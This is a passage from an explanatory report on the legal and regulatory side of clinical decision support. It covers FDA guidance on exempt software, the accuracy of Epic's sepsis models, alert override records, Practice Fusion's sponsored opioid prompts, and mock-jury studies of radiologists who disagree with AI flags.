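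Another argument against a legal duty to prove that doctors reviewed each recommendation is that they have always consulted textbooks and colleagues without the FDA's involvement, and are responsible for how they use the advice. Such a duty could easily become another box that hurried doctors tick without reading. Device law also seems an awkward place for it, since that law governs products far more than notes, but this is a reason to put the duty elsewhere, such as in hospital policy or the rules on medical records.

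One argument against the exemption is that the FDA asks whether a decision is urgent, but hospital doctors can be short of time even when it isn't. A kidney specialist with a full clinic may have weeks to choose a form of dialysis but only four minutes to look at the screen. In the agency's examples, the professional simply "is expected to have" sufficient time, and the guidance contains no test of whether a particular hospital's staff do.

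Opaque models are harder for doctors to review. A doctor can compare a patient with a guideline line by line, but she can't do that with a model that has learned from thousands of records. Knowing the make-up of the training data tells her whether the model suits patients like hers, but not why it gave a particular answer. The FDA still wants doctors to be able to understand how the logic applied to the patient. In the 2026 text, however, it asks for less about the method and encourages developers to avoid information overload by putting the details most relevant to the decision first. Doctors are more likely to read a short explanation, so the change may well increase actual review, but the explanation will be a weaker check on the software.

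### Generative AI and the FDA's discussion paper

The 2026 guidance mentions AI only in passing, giving "AI/ML techniques" as an example of a method, and does not address generative AI models, which write text. These models can produce a fluent rationale for any recommendation. If the rationale cites a guideline, the doctor can look up the guideline, which may be enough to meet the fourth condition, but a rationale with no citation is only more output from the same model.

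One of the webinar's examples involves software that resembles generative AI, though the example doesn't use the term. The software takes a radiologist's findings and drafts a summary for the report, including a specific diagnosis. A professional should then review, revise and finalise the draft. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on such software as long as it doesn't analyse the image itself. The example includes no requirement to keep the draft.

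The FDA addressed generative AI directly in a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026. According to the agency's introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the paper's core as a scale with two dimensions, one running from giving information to acting autonomously and the other measuring the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

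The FDA is also exploring whether to evaluate these products somewhat as hospitals credential clinicians. A product would first face benchmark tests of its knowledge and safety, and then have to perform under real or realistic clinical conditions, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA is considering this approach because nobody can test every question a user might type, the products can answer similar questions differently, and many of them run on another company's model, whose training data the device maker can't fully see. These problems also make the fourth condition harder to meet, since a developer can't fully describe data it can't fully see.

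The paper also covers agents, systems that carry out several steps and use other software on their own. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency asked whether "reduced opportunities for human review" call for more oversight. The theory behind the Cures Act exemption fits such systems badly, because a doctor who finds that an agent has already ordered a test is reviewing an action rather than advice, and may have to undo it.

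Comments closed on 19 October. The FDA received more than 500, with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed the two-dimensional scale but asked the agency not to apply it to software outside the statutory definition. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves.

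Congress may redraw the line. In November Senator Bill Cassidy, the chairman of the Senate health committee, released a draft of the PATIENT AI Act. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) explains that the bill would specify which AI products fall under the FDA and which fall under the federal office for health information technology. The bill would also let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis.

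## Alerts that prompt an order: sepsis scores and Practice Fusion's opioid prompts

Alerts are better documented than the explanations in exempt tools, because the hospital's record system usually logs each alert with the clinician's response. But even a complete log can omit whether an alert contained anything new to the clinician and who chose the treatments it listed.

### From data to log entry

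Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, followed one alert through every step in 15 US primary care clinics. It appeared for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, and it worked by fixed rules. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, describe the early steps of a different kind of alert, based on a sepsis model from Epic Systems, one of the largest vendors of record systems. Together they give the usual sequence:

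1. The record system collects data from the chart. The kidney alert used laboratory values and blood pressure readings. The sepsis model used a wider set, including whether the patient was on antibiotics.
2. The software calculates a score or applies a rule. The sepsis model produced a number from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes.
3. The system compares the score with a threshold. Epic suggested between five and eight, and a committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, chose six.
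4. A pop-up appears. The kidney alert opened with the patient's chart, explained why it had fired and linked to guidelines.
5. The pop-up suggests orders. The kidney alert came with two boxes already ticked, one for a drug at a set dose and one for a blood test. It also offered an electronic consultation with a kidney specialist.
6. The clinician responds. Accepting the kidney alert moved the ticked orders to a shopping cart, where the doctor could sign, hold or cancel them. To close it without ordering, the doctor had to defer it to the next visit or override it and choose a reason from a list.
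7. The system logs the alert, the response and any reason, and tags an order that came through the alert.

A signed order enters the chart, and the doctor may mention the new drug in the note. The tag and the override reason stay in a separate database, which the researchers had to query. A colleague reading the note would probably see that the patient had started a drug, but not that software had picked the drug and the dose.

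Hospitals can design alerts that add information to the chart. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (2018) describes one that let emergency nurses record the result of a swallowing test in the pop-up, which then filled in the patient's flowsheet. Other alerts wait in a doctor's inbox instead of interrupting. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (2019), Amroze, Field and colleagues tested whether such logs could show when primary care doctors opened one of these alerts and what they did next.

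### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). In 2021 a University of Michigan team published an external validation, a test on patients from a hospital whose data Epic had not used to build the model. The team studied adults admitted to Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospital stays. At a threshold of six, the model raised alerts on 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, was 12%.

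The team also reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.63. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients.

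The 2021 team counted scores up to the time when a patient met the criteria for sepsis. Doctors often act before then, so Kamran and colleagues asked how well the model did before anyone had begun to treat. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. As signs that a clinician already suspected it, they took orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which can rise in severe infection. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the criteria. The results depended heavily on which scores they counted:

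| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before treatment began, the model did no better than chance. Kamran and colleagues suspect that much of its apparent accuracy came from clinicians' decisions. Researchers call this label leakage, because the data contain clues to the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

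Suppose the resident in the invented case had grown worried at 1:50 a.m. and started antibiotics. The model takes in the new drug, and at 2:10 the score crosses the threshold. The resident sees the banner and takes it as independent confirmation of his judgment, although the score rose partly because he had started antibiotics. Anyone who reads the chart later might also count two independent warnings where there was only one. False reassurance is more dangerous. The score may stay low because nobody has ordered anything yet, and a doctor who is reassured by it is relying on colleagues who haven't noticed the problem either.

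The leak may not explain the whole drop, because the chart holds less data of every kind early in a stay, which makes prediction harder. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. A lactate order is also an imperfect sign of suspicion, because national quality measures encourage hospitals to begin sepsis care early. The comparison between the two models is therefore better evidence of leakage than the 0.47 alone.

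Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and published positive effects on patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. One before-and-after study reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after an alert based on the model went live. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider that study prone to bias, partly because it identified patients by billing codes, and a hospital that looks harder for sepsis will also find milder cases.

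### How the current version performs

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The original was a weighted sum of the patient's data, while the new one combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can train it on its own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, with the old version running unseen in the background. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the team counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases the model detected, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians.

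The 2024 result therefore doesn't apply to the new version, but in August 2025 Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the original, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2. If a note records only "sepsis alert fired", a court can't tell from it whether the model's predictions before treatment were close to chance or fairly good.

The new results still depend on clinicians' behaviour because of how sepsis is defined. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a standard definition that counts a patient as a case only if clinicians ordered both cultures and antibiotics. A low score for a patient whose sepsis everyone missed would therefore count as correct. Live alerts can also prompt orders that later make the alerts look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but they found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that the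 new alerts did not create many extra cases.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the second problem by hiding the scores from clinicians when they ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, in 2024. The AUROC was 0.89. Counting only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic made no difference under the Sepsis-3 definition. Counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75, although a measure of precision improved. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which seems a little generous given the lactate result.

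False alarms are now the larger weakness. In Wong's study, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms would have flagged a fifth of all encounters, and about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis.

Even these figures may overstate the model's accuracy, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). Most tests take the highest score from each hospital stay, whereas a doctor receives alerts one at a time. In 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, the AUROC was 0.86 when measured by stay and 0.62 when measured by individual prediction, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. The 0.62 is probably near the bottom of the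 range, because these hospitals had not trained the model on their own patients. Wong's four systems, which had trained it on theirs, scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on a comparable measure.

Hospitals often mute an alert for several hours after it fires, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They explain that patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, which then silences the later, useful one. Where alerts are muted, a nurse or doctor may therefore have received no warning at the critical time even though the score was high. An investigator would need the hospital's alert settings as well as the score to establish whether this happened.

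A correct alert may still come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The median alert in Dutta's test came 3.4 hours before that point. The comparison is rough, because people reading a case for a survey are probably readier to suspect sepsis than a busy resident.

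These numbers matter for liability because a doctor has a fair reason to doubt an alert that is usually wrong. To use that defence, which jurors may not accept, the doctor would need to know the alert's version, its threshold and its accuracy at that hospital, none of which appears in an ordinary note.

### Override reasons and alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians receive so many false or irrelevant alerts that they stop paying attention to them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that some override rates exceed 90% and that habitual overriding can cause clinicians to miss alerts that would have prevented harm. At one hospital, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023). Rates can be much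 lower. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* (2023) covers 46,212 medication alerts in Saudi Arabia, where physicians overrode 22% to 29%.

An override rate doesn't show whether the clinician or the alert was at fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) lists alerts that appear to the wrong person or at the wrong time. One prompts physicians to check a patient's home medications before the pharmacists have finished their part. Another, meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital, also appears when an outpatient doctor opens the record. Clinicians are right to dismiss these alerts, but the habit may carry over to alerts that matter.

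Samal and colleagues tried to make doctors stop and think by demanding a reason. Their alert fired 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 742 times (60%). Because the system would not close the alert otherwise, every override has a reason on file:

| Reason chosen | Times |
|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Will review chart | 188 |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 |
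| Other | 81 |
| Will order different dose | 11 |

Doctors deferred the alert another 182 times by clicking "remind me next visit", which required no reason. As a result, about one in five dismissals has no explanation. Samal and colleagues suggest that some doctors may have used the button as a workaround.

They interpret the three most common reasons as a sign that doctors understood the advice and had good grounds to wait. That is plausible for many doctors, but the alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the chart, often before any conversation with the patient. "Will discuss with patient" is true of almost every visit and is also a quick way to dismiss a pop-up. All three reasons are promises, and a colleague reading them can't tell whether the doctor followed through. An unkept promise could even hurt the doctor in a lawsuit if the chart shows no second blood pressure reading.

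The 98 comments that doctors typed were more informative, though uneven. Some gave a clinical reason in two words, such as a past allergic reaction to the recommended type of drug. Others said that a specialist was managing the patient's blood pressure. One was just the letter "x", and in another a doctor demanded, in capitals, the removal of an alert that stopped a visit from starting. A short comment about an allergy would have been useful in the note, where the next doctor could read it.

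Researchers can lose the same distinction when they analyse alerts in bulk. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (2026) counts a response as meaningful if the doctor acted through the alert, for example by placing an order, and puts acknowledgments, deferrals and dismissals in the other category. The method is reasonable for comparing large numbers of alerts, but it does not distinguish a careful refusal from a reflex click.

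### Default orders

The ticked boxes in the kidney alert were default orders, which go forward unless the clinician unticks them. Default orders save time when the suggestion is right, and they work because people tend to leave a default alone. Doctors in the trial were more cautious, signing about a third of the orders for a new drug that they had placed in the cart and about a third of the blood tests. Nobody signed an order for the kidney consultation.

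Doctors accepted some defaults by accident. The researchers reviewed eight prescriptions that doctors had later cancelled as errors, and in four of them the patient had pointed out the mistake, though four cases are too few to give an error rate. One patient spotted losartan, a blood pressure drug, in a visit summary and wrote that it was "a medication on my list that I have never taken". The doctor replied that there might have been a misunderstanding and cancelled the prescription. Until the patient complained, the chart showed an ordinary prescription with a doctor's signature, and only the database tag indicated how it got there.

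The alert also influenced orders that doctors did not place through it. The trial randomly assigned doctors to see the alert or to practise as usual while it fired silently. Doctors who saw it placed an order in line with its advice for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% in the other group. Since they signed few orders through the pop-up, Samal and colleagues infer that many doctors closed it and ordered the treatment themselves. The database records such an order with the same drug, route and form as one signed through the alert, but without the alert's tag. The trial shows the alert's effect on prescribing across the two groups, but nobody can tell from a single order whether the doctor would have written it anyway.

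### Practice Fusion's opioid prompts

The kidney alert recommended treatment from clinical guidelines, but Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, built prompts to increase a drug company's sales. It gave doctors its record system for free and earned money partly from drug companies that sponsored alerts. In January 2020 it admitted to taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer that court documents call "Pharma Co. X". Reuters identified the manufacturer as Purdue Pharma, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020). The prompts were fixed rules and involved no machine learning, despite the headline's reference to AI.

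The details come from the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true. The companies first discussed using the record system to screen patients for a history of substance abuse but dropped the idea. Practice Fusion then estimated that an alert about pain could bring the manufacturer 2,777 additional patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the return on investment out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. Under a contract that took effect in March 2016, the manufacturer agreed to pay $959,700.

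The aim was to sell more extended-release opioids, which last longer than immediate-release ones and carry a greater risk of overdose. The manufacturer's main product was labeled only for severe pain that needed round-the-clock treatment and that alternatives could not adequately control. That same month, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to start with immediate-release opioids when treating chronic pain. Staff at both companies read the guideline while designing the alert and left out its recommendations.

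The finished program had three prompts. The first encouraged the clinician to record a pain score. The second suggested a longer questionnaire, the Brief Pain Inventory, for patients with a chronic pain diagnosis or at least two recent scores of four or more out of ten. The third was for a follow-up plan, and appeared if the patient had scored four or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire. The clinician filled in the plan from a menu of nine options, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and "Opioid Therapy", with extended-release drugs named in brackets.

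The drug company's marketers had asked for extended-release opioids to appear on the menu. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience in treating pain, approved the change. The menu presented these drugs as equal to the other options, even for patients who had never taken an opioid. A list of options does little to protect against automation bias when a sponsor has helped to write it.

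The prompts ran from July 2016 until the spring of 2019 and appeared more than 230 million times. Clinicians who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. That comparison is weaker than the kidney trial's, because the prompts were not randomized and doctors with more patients in pain would have triggered more of them. Practice Fusion did tell the manufacturer in December 2016 that it saw a general shift from immediate-release to extended-release drugs. Its figures showed that patients on extended-release opioids were the least likely to report a reduction in pain. Those patients may have been in worse pain to begin with, so the figures don't prove that the drugs worked badly, but they gave the companies no reason to promote them.

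A prescriber's record would have shown none of this. The chart would have contained pain scores, perhaps a completed questionnaire, and a plan that listed opioid therapy, all of which looked like careful medicine. The companies treated the program as unbranded, so doctors saw no product name that might have made them suspicious. A doctor who did not know about the sponsor could not have recorded its influence. A full record of which tool ran would have had to include who wrote the rule and who paid for it.

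The company had much better data. Within five months it could report that the prompts had appeared during 21 million visits to 97,000 clinicians, and it could break down changes in prescribing by specialty. It used this information to show its sponsor the results.

Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion under the Anti-Kickback Statute, which forbids payments for recommending goods that federal health programs cover and does not require proof that a doctor was negligent or a patient was harmed. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company agreed to pay $145 million, of which about $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture. The rest settled civil claims, including some about thirteen other sponsored alert arrangements and how the company had obtained certification for its software. Those claims remain allegations, except for the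 conduct the company admitted in the criminal case.

The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) suspended the charges for three years, provided the company met certain conditions. The company had already removed its sponsored alerts, and an independent organisation had to approve any new one. It also had to publish the underlying emails, contracts and presentations online for the length of the agreement. A doctor facing a malpractice claim over one of these prescriptions would have needed those files, because the patient's chart would have shown the opioid as the doctor's own choice.

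## The radiologist who disagrees with AI: mock-jury experiments

A doctor may have good reason to dismiss an alert that is usually wrong, but a malpractice jury is likely to be judging a case in which the alert was right. Two experiments, both in radiology, have measured how mock jurors react. They come from a group around Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist, and Grayson Baird at Brown University. The researchers chose radiology because AI is more established in daily practice there than elsewhere in medicine, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

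### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

The group published its first experiment in NEJM AI on 22 May 2025, with 1,334 US adults as mock jurors. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist sued after missing a brain bleed, and 682 about one sued after missing lung cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

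Each story had five versions, and each participant read one of them, chosen at random. In the control version the radiologist worked without AI. In the others, the software either missed the abnormality too or flagged it. Some jurors also learned how often the software was wrong. They read either that 1% of the scans it cleared did contain the abnormality (its false omission rate) or that 50% of the scans it flagged did not (its false discovery rate). These are the shares who sided with the plaintiff:

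| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, false omission rate 1% | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, false discovery rate 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the software correctly flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share of mock jurors who found against the radiologist rose by about 17 percentage points in the bleed case and 13 in the cancer case. When the software missed the abnormality as well, the share fell only slightly, and the six-point drop in the bleed case could easily be chance (p = 0.33).

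Telling jurors the AI's error rates made a large difference in the bleed case. Jurors who knew that half the flags were false sided with the plaintiff about as often as those who read that no AI was involved. In the cancer case, the error rates shifted opinion by only six or seven points. With roughly 136 people reading each version, differences of that size may be due to chance. The researchers suggest that jurors may have judged the two illnesses and their outcomes differently.

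Bernstein calls the effect of a correct flag an "AI penalty". In Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, he attributes it to people thinking that AI is magic and gets everything right. That fits the effect of the error rates, but another explanation is less flattering to the radiologist. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who wrote often about malpractice, observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and lay jurors can see it, they are reluctant to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. When the AI correctly flags an abnormality, it has pointed it out to the radiologist in time. Even jurors who don't overrate the software could think that a radiologist who was warned has less of an excuse than one who wasn't, and to that extent the penalty seems fair.

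### How often a flag is wrong

The false discovery rate is the share of flagged scans that are normal. People easily confuse it with the false positive rate, which is the share of normal scans that the software flags. The two rates can be very different.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, cite a review that put the sensitivity of AI for chest X-rays at 0.87 and its specificity at 0.89. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal scans that the software flags, and specificity is the share of normal scans that it clears. Suppose a hospital runs such software on 1,000 scans, of which 100 are abnormal:

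1. Among the 100 abnormal scans, the software flags 87 and misses 13.
2. Among the 900 normal scans, it clears 801 and flags 99.
3. It has flagged 186 scans in all, and 99 of them are normal, so the false discovery rate is 99/186, or 53%.
4. It has cleared 814 scans, and 13 of them are abnormal, so the false omission rate is 13/814, or 1.6%.

These rates are close to the ones the mock jurors read. They depend heavily on prevalence, the share of scans that are abnormal to begin with. The same software produces very different results in other groups of patients:

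| Abnormal scans per 1,000 | True flags | False flags | False discovery rate | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 435 | 55 | 11% | 13% |
| 100 | 87 | 99 | 53% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 9 | 109 | 93% | 0.1% |

A plaintiff's lawyer could tell the jury that this software is wrong about only 11% of normal scans, and the defence could reply that more than half of its alarms are false. Both would be right, but the experiment suggests that the choice of number may matter a good deal. The defence would have trouble finding the share of false alarms in the vendor's documents. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 UK consultation draft, would have AI platforms send the sensitivity and specificity for each abnormality along with the results. Those figures would help, but to calculate the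 share of false alarms, an expert witness would also need to know how common the abnormality is among the hospital's own patients.

A false discovery rate of 50% doesn't clearly favour the radiologist, either. In the worked example, a scan has a 10% chance of being abnormal before the software runs and a 47% chance once the software flags it. If the suspected abnormality is a brain bleed and the patient is about to receive a drug that makes bleeding worse, a 47% chance is a strong reason to look again. A competent plaintiff's lawyer would make this argument, but the mock jurors heard no lawyers.

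In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, only 12 agreed that false alarms from their brain-bleed software were rare enough to be acceptable. Two said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression.

### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

The group's second experiment, published in Nature Health on 10 March 2026, presented the same brain-bleed case to 282 participants. In the case, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms, and doctors order a CT scan to rule out bleeding before they give t-PA, a blood thinner. The software correctly flags the scan, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient receives the drug, which causes irreversible brain damage.

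Half the jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it without AI and then again with it, and had reached the same wrong conclusion both times. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff after the single read and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double read (p = 0.0002). The double read helped the radiologist. One sentence in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) says the opposite, although the article's figures are right. Penn State described jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the plaintiff after the single read, but the relative increase was 41%.

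The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% of jurors in the 2025 experiment who sided with the plaintiff when the radiologist had no AI. Reading the scan unaided first may therefore cancel the AI penalty, though the two figures come from separate groups of jurors.

In the experiment, the double reader both looked at the scan twice and formed an opinion before seeing the software's. The preprint does not establish which of these made jurors view the radiologist more favorably. In AJMC's interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein accepts that double reading takes longer and leaves it to each practice to weigh the time against the legal risk. If jurors mainly want an independent opinion, a radiologist could save time by reading the scan once and then checking only the area that the software marked.

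The jurors' leniency is a little odd, because the double reader had a second chance, with a warning on the screen, and kept the first answer. Psychologists would call that anchoring. But Sánchez describes sound reliance on a tool as forming one's own view first and then using the software's output as a check, and jurors may have recognised that process as diligence.

The mock jurors also accepted the order of events because it was part of the story they were given. In a real case the radiologist would have to prove it, perhaps with a time-stamped first impression or a log showing when the software's marks appeared on the screen. The Royal College's draft makes this harder in one respect, since it calls for the software to finish before the radiologist starts reading. The first read can then be independent only if the image viewer hides the marks, which the draft recommends for trainees.

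### How much the mock juries can tell us

Mock jurors in these experiments read a short scenario online. They didn't see the scan, hear expert witnesses or deliberate with one another. Jurors in the 2026 study were told that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances, but no expert explained what that standard required. Real jurors would hear from experts on both sides, and it is hard to guess whether this would shrink or enlarge the effect of a flag.

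In every version, the radiologist was wrong and any flag from the software was right. Participants answered only one question, about breach of duty, whereas a real plaintiff must also prove that the breach caused the injury. The differences between versions are therefore much better evidence than the percentages themselves, none of which estimates a radiologist's chance of losing a lawsuit. No one knows whether a double read would help when the software misses the abnormality too.

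The researchers used invented cases because most real claims settle privately or take years to reach a verdict. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the 2026 study, thinks the results can help someone decide whether to settle. That seems right, since lawyers base settlements on what they expect a jury to do.

### Liability for following or rejecting AI

Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* summarises a 2019 legal analysis that predates these experiments. W. Nicholson Price and colleagues considered eight scenarios and concluded that US doctors would face liability only if they departed from the standard of care and the patient came to harm. The safest use of AI was therefore to confirm what the doctor already planned to do. They regretted this because software used only to confirm a doctor's plans can't improve them.

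Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested lay opinion among 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. In the scenario, software recommends either a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

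When the software recommended the standard dose, Americans rated accepting it at 5.45 and rejecting it at 4.74. German physicians rated them at 6.03 and 5.31. When the software recommended a nonstandard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting it about equally. Price's group had expected the law to punish doctors who follow unusual advice, but the mock jurors did not do so. They gave the lowest ratings to the doctor who rejected advice that matched ordinary practice.

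A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag is in a similar position, although the cancer doctor chose between two doses while the radiologist failed to see something. The differences in ratings were also modest. Even the lowest average was above the midpoint of the scale, so people found most decisions fairly reasonable.

English judges decide negligence cases without a jury. They ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, and whether that opinion stands up to logic. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, an article in the Medical Law Review, argues that a doctor need not follow software just because it is more accurate on average. Software that beats the average doctor may not beat this doctor with this patient. In her view, a duty to follow a recommendation can arise only if three conditions hold:

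- The use of the tool is lawful and suits the patient.
- A body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, has endorsed the tool.
- The doctor can understand in clinical terms why the tool produced its output.

Even then, the doctor may depart from the advice but has to give a clinical explanation. If endorsed software has outlined a bright patch on a brain scan, a radiologist who disagrees would need to say why the patch isn't blood.

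Berz is also cautious about following AI. Relying on an endorsed tool is reasonable to begin with, but the doctor loses that protection by using the tool outside its intended purpose or ignoring evidence that contradicts it. If the stakes are high and the software doesn't explain its answer, the doctor may have to investigate further. This is a sensible account of how the law might develop, but it relies on general negligence cases, and a court could disagree.

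Doctors' organisations expect their members to carry most of the risk for now. The UK's Medical Protection Society has warned that doctors could bear full liability when software misses a lung tumour, according to the Arabic-language news report *بريطانيا* (Arab48, 2026). The society wants the government to treat AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so that developers share the liability. In its draft, the Royal College says radiologists remain legally responsible for interpreting the image whether or not they used AI.

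### What hospitals keep

Radiologists have argued for years about whether to keep the marks that software makes on images. In the 2010s the dispute concerned computer-aided detection (CAD), which marked suspicious areas on mammograms. *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS* (Ridley, 2015) reports a survey of 47 radiologists in which 23% generally archived the marks, 72% rarely or never did, and 81% worried that archived marks would lead to more lawsuits or greater liability. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that most radiologists who used CAD did not routinely keep its marks.

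Berlin supported discarding CAD marks. He compared them to informal chats with a colleague, which nobody files, and said they were not part of the medical record. Eliot Siegel and Jonathan Mezrich of the University of Maryland replied that radiologists bill for CAD but not for chats. They thought a radiologist would struggle to explain in court why information behind a diagnosis no longer existed. They also advised recording the software version, because a later version might find what the earlier one missed. Siegel and Mezrich had the better argument, and it is stronger now that a flag can affect urgent treatment.

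Practice still varies. Parikh and Lexa (2026) report in *Radiologist burnout* that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the images in their picture archive (PACS). Software can burn its marks into a copy of the image or send them as a separate layer that the radiologist can switch on and off. In its draft, the Royal College prefers the newer formats that store findings as structured data, and notes that AI platforms hold the images only temporarily before deleting them. If the hospital doesn't keep the result, there may be no other copy.

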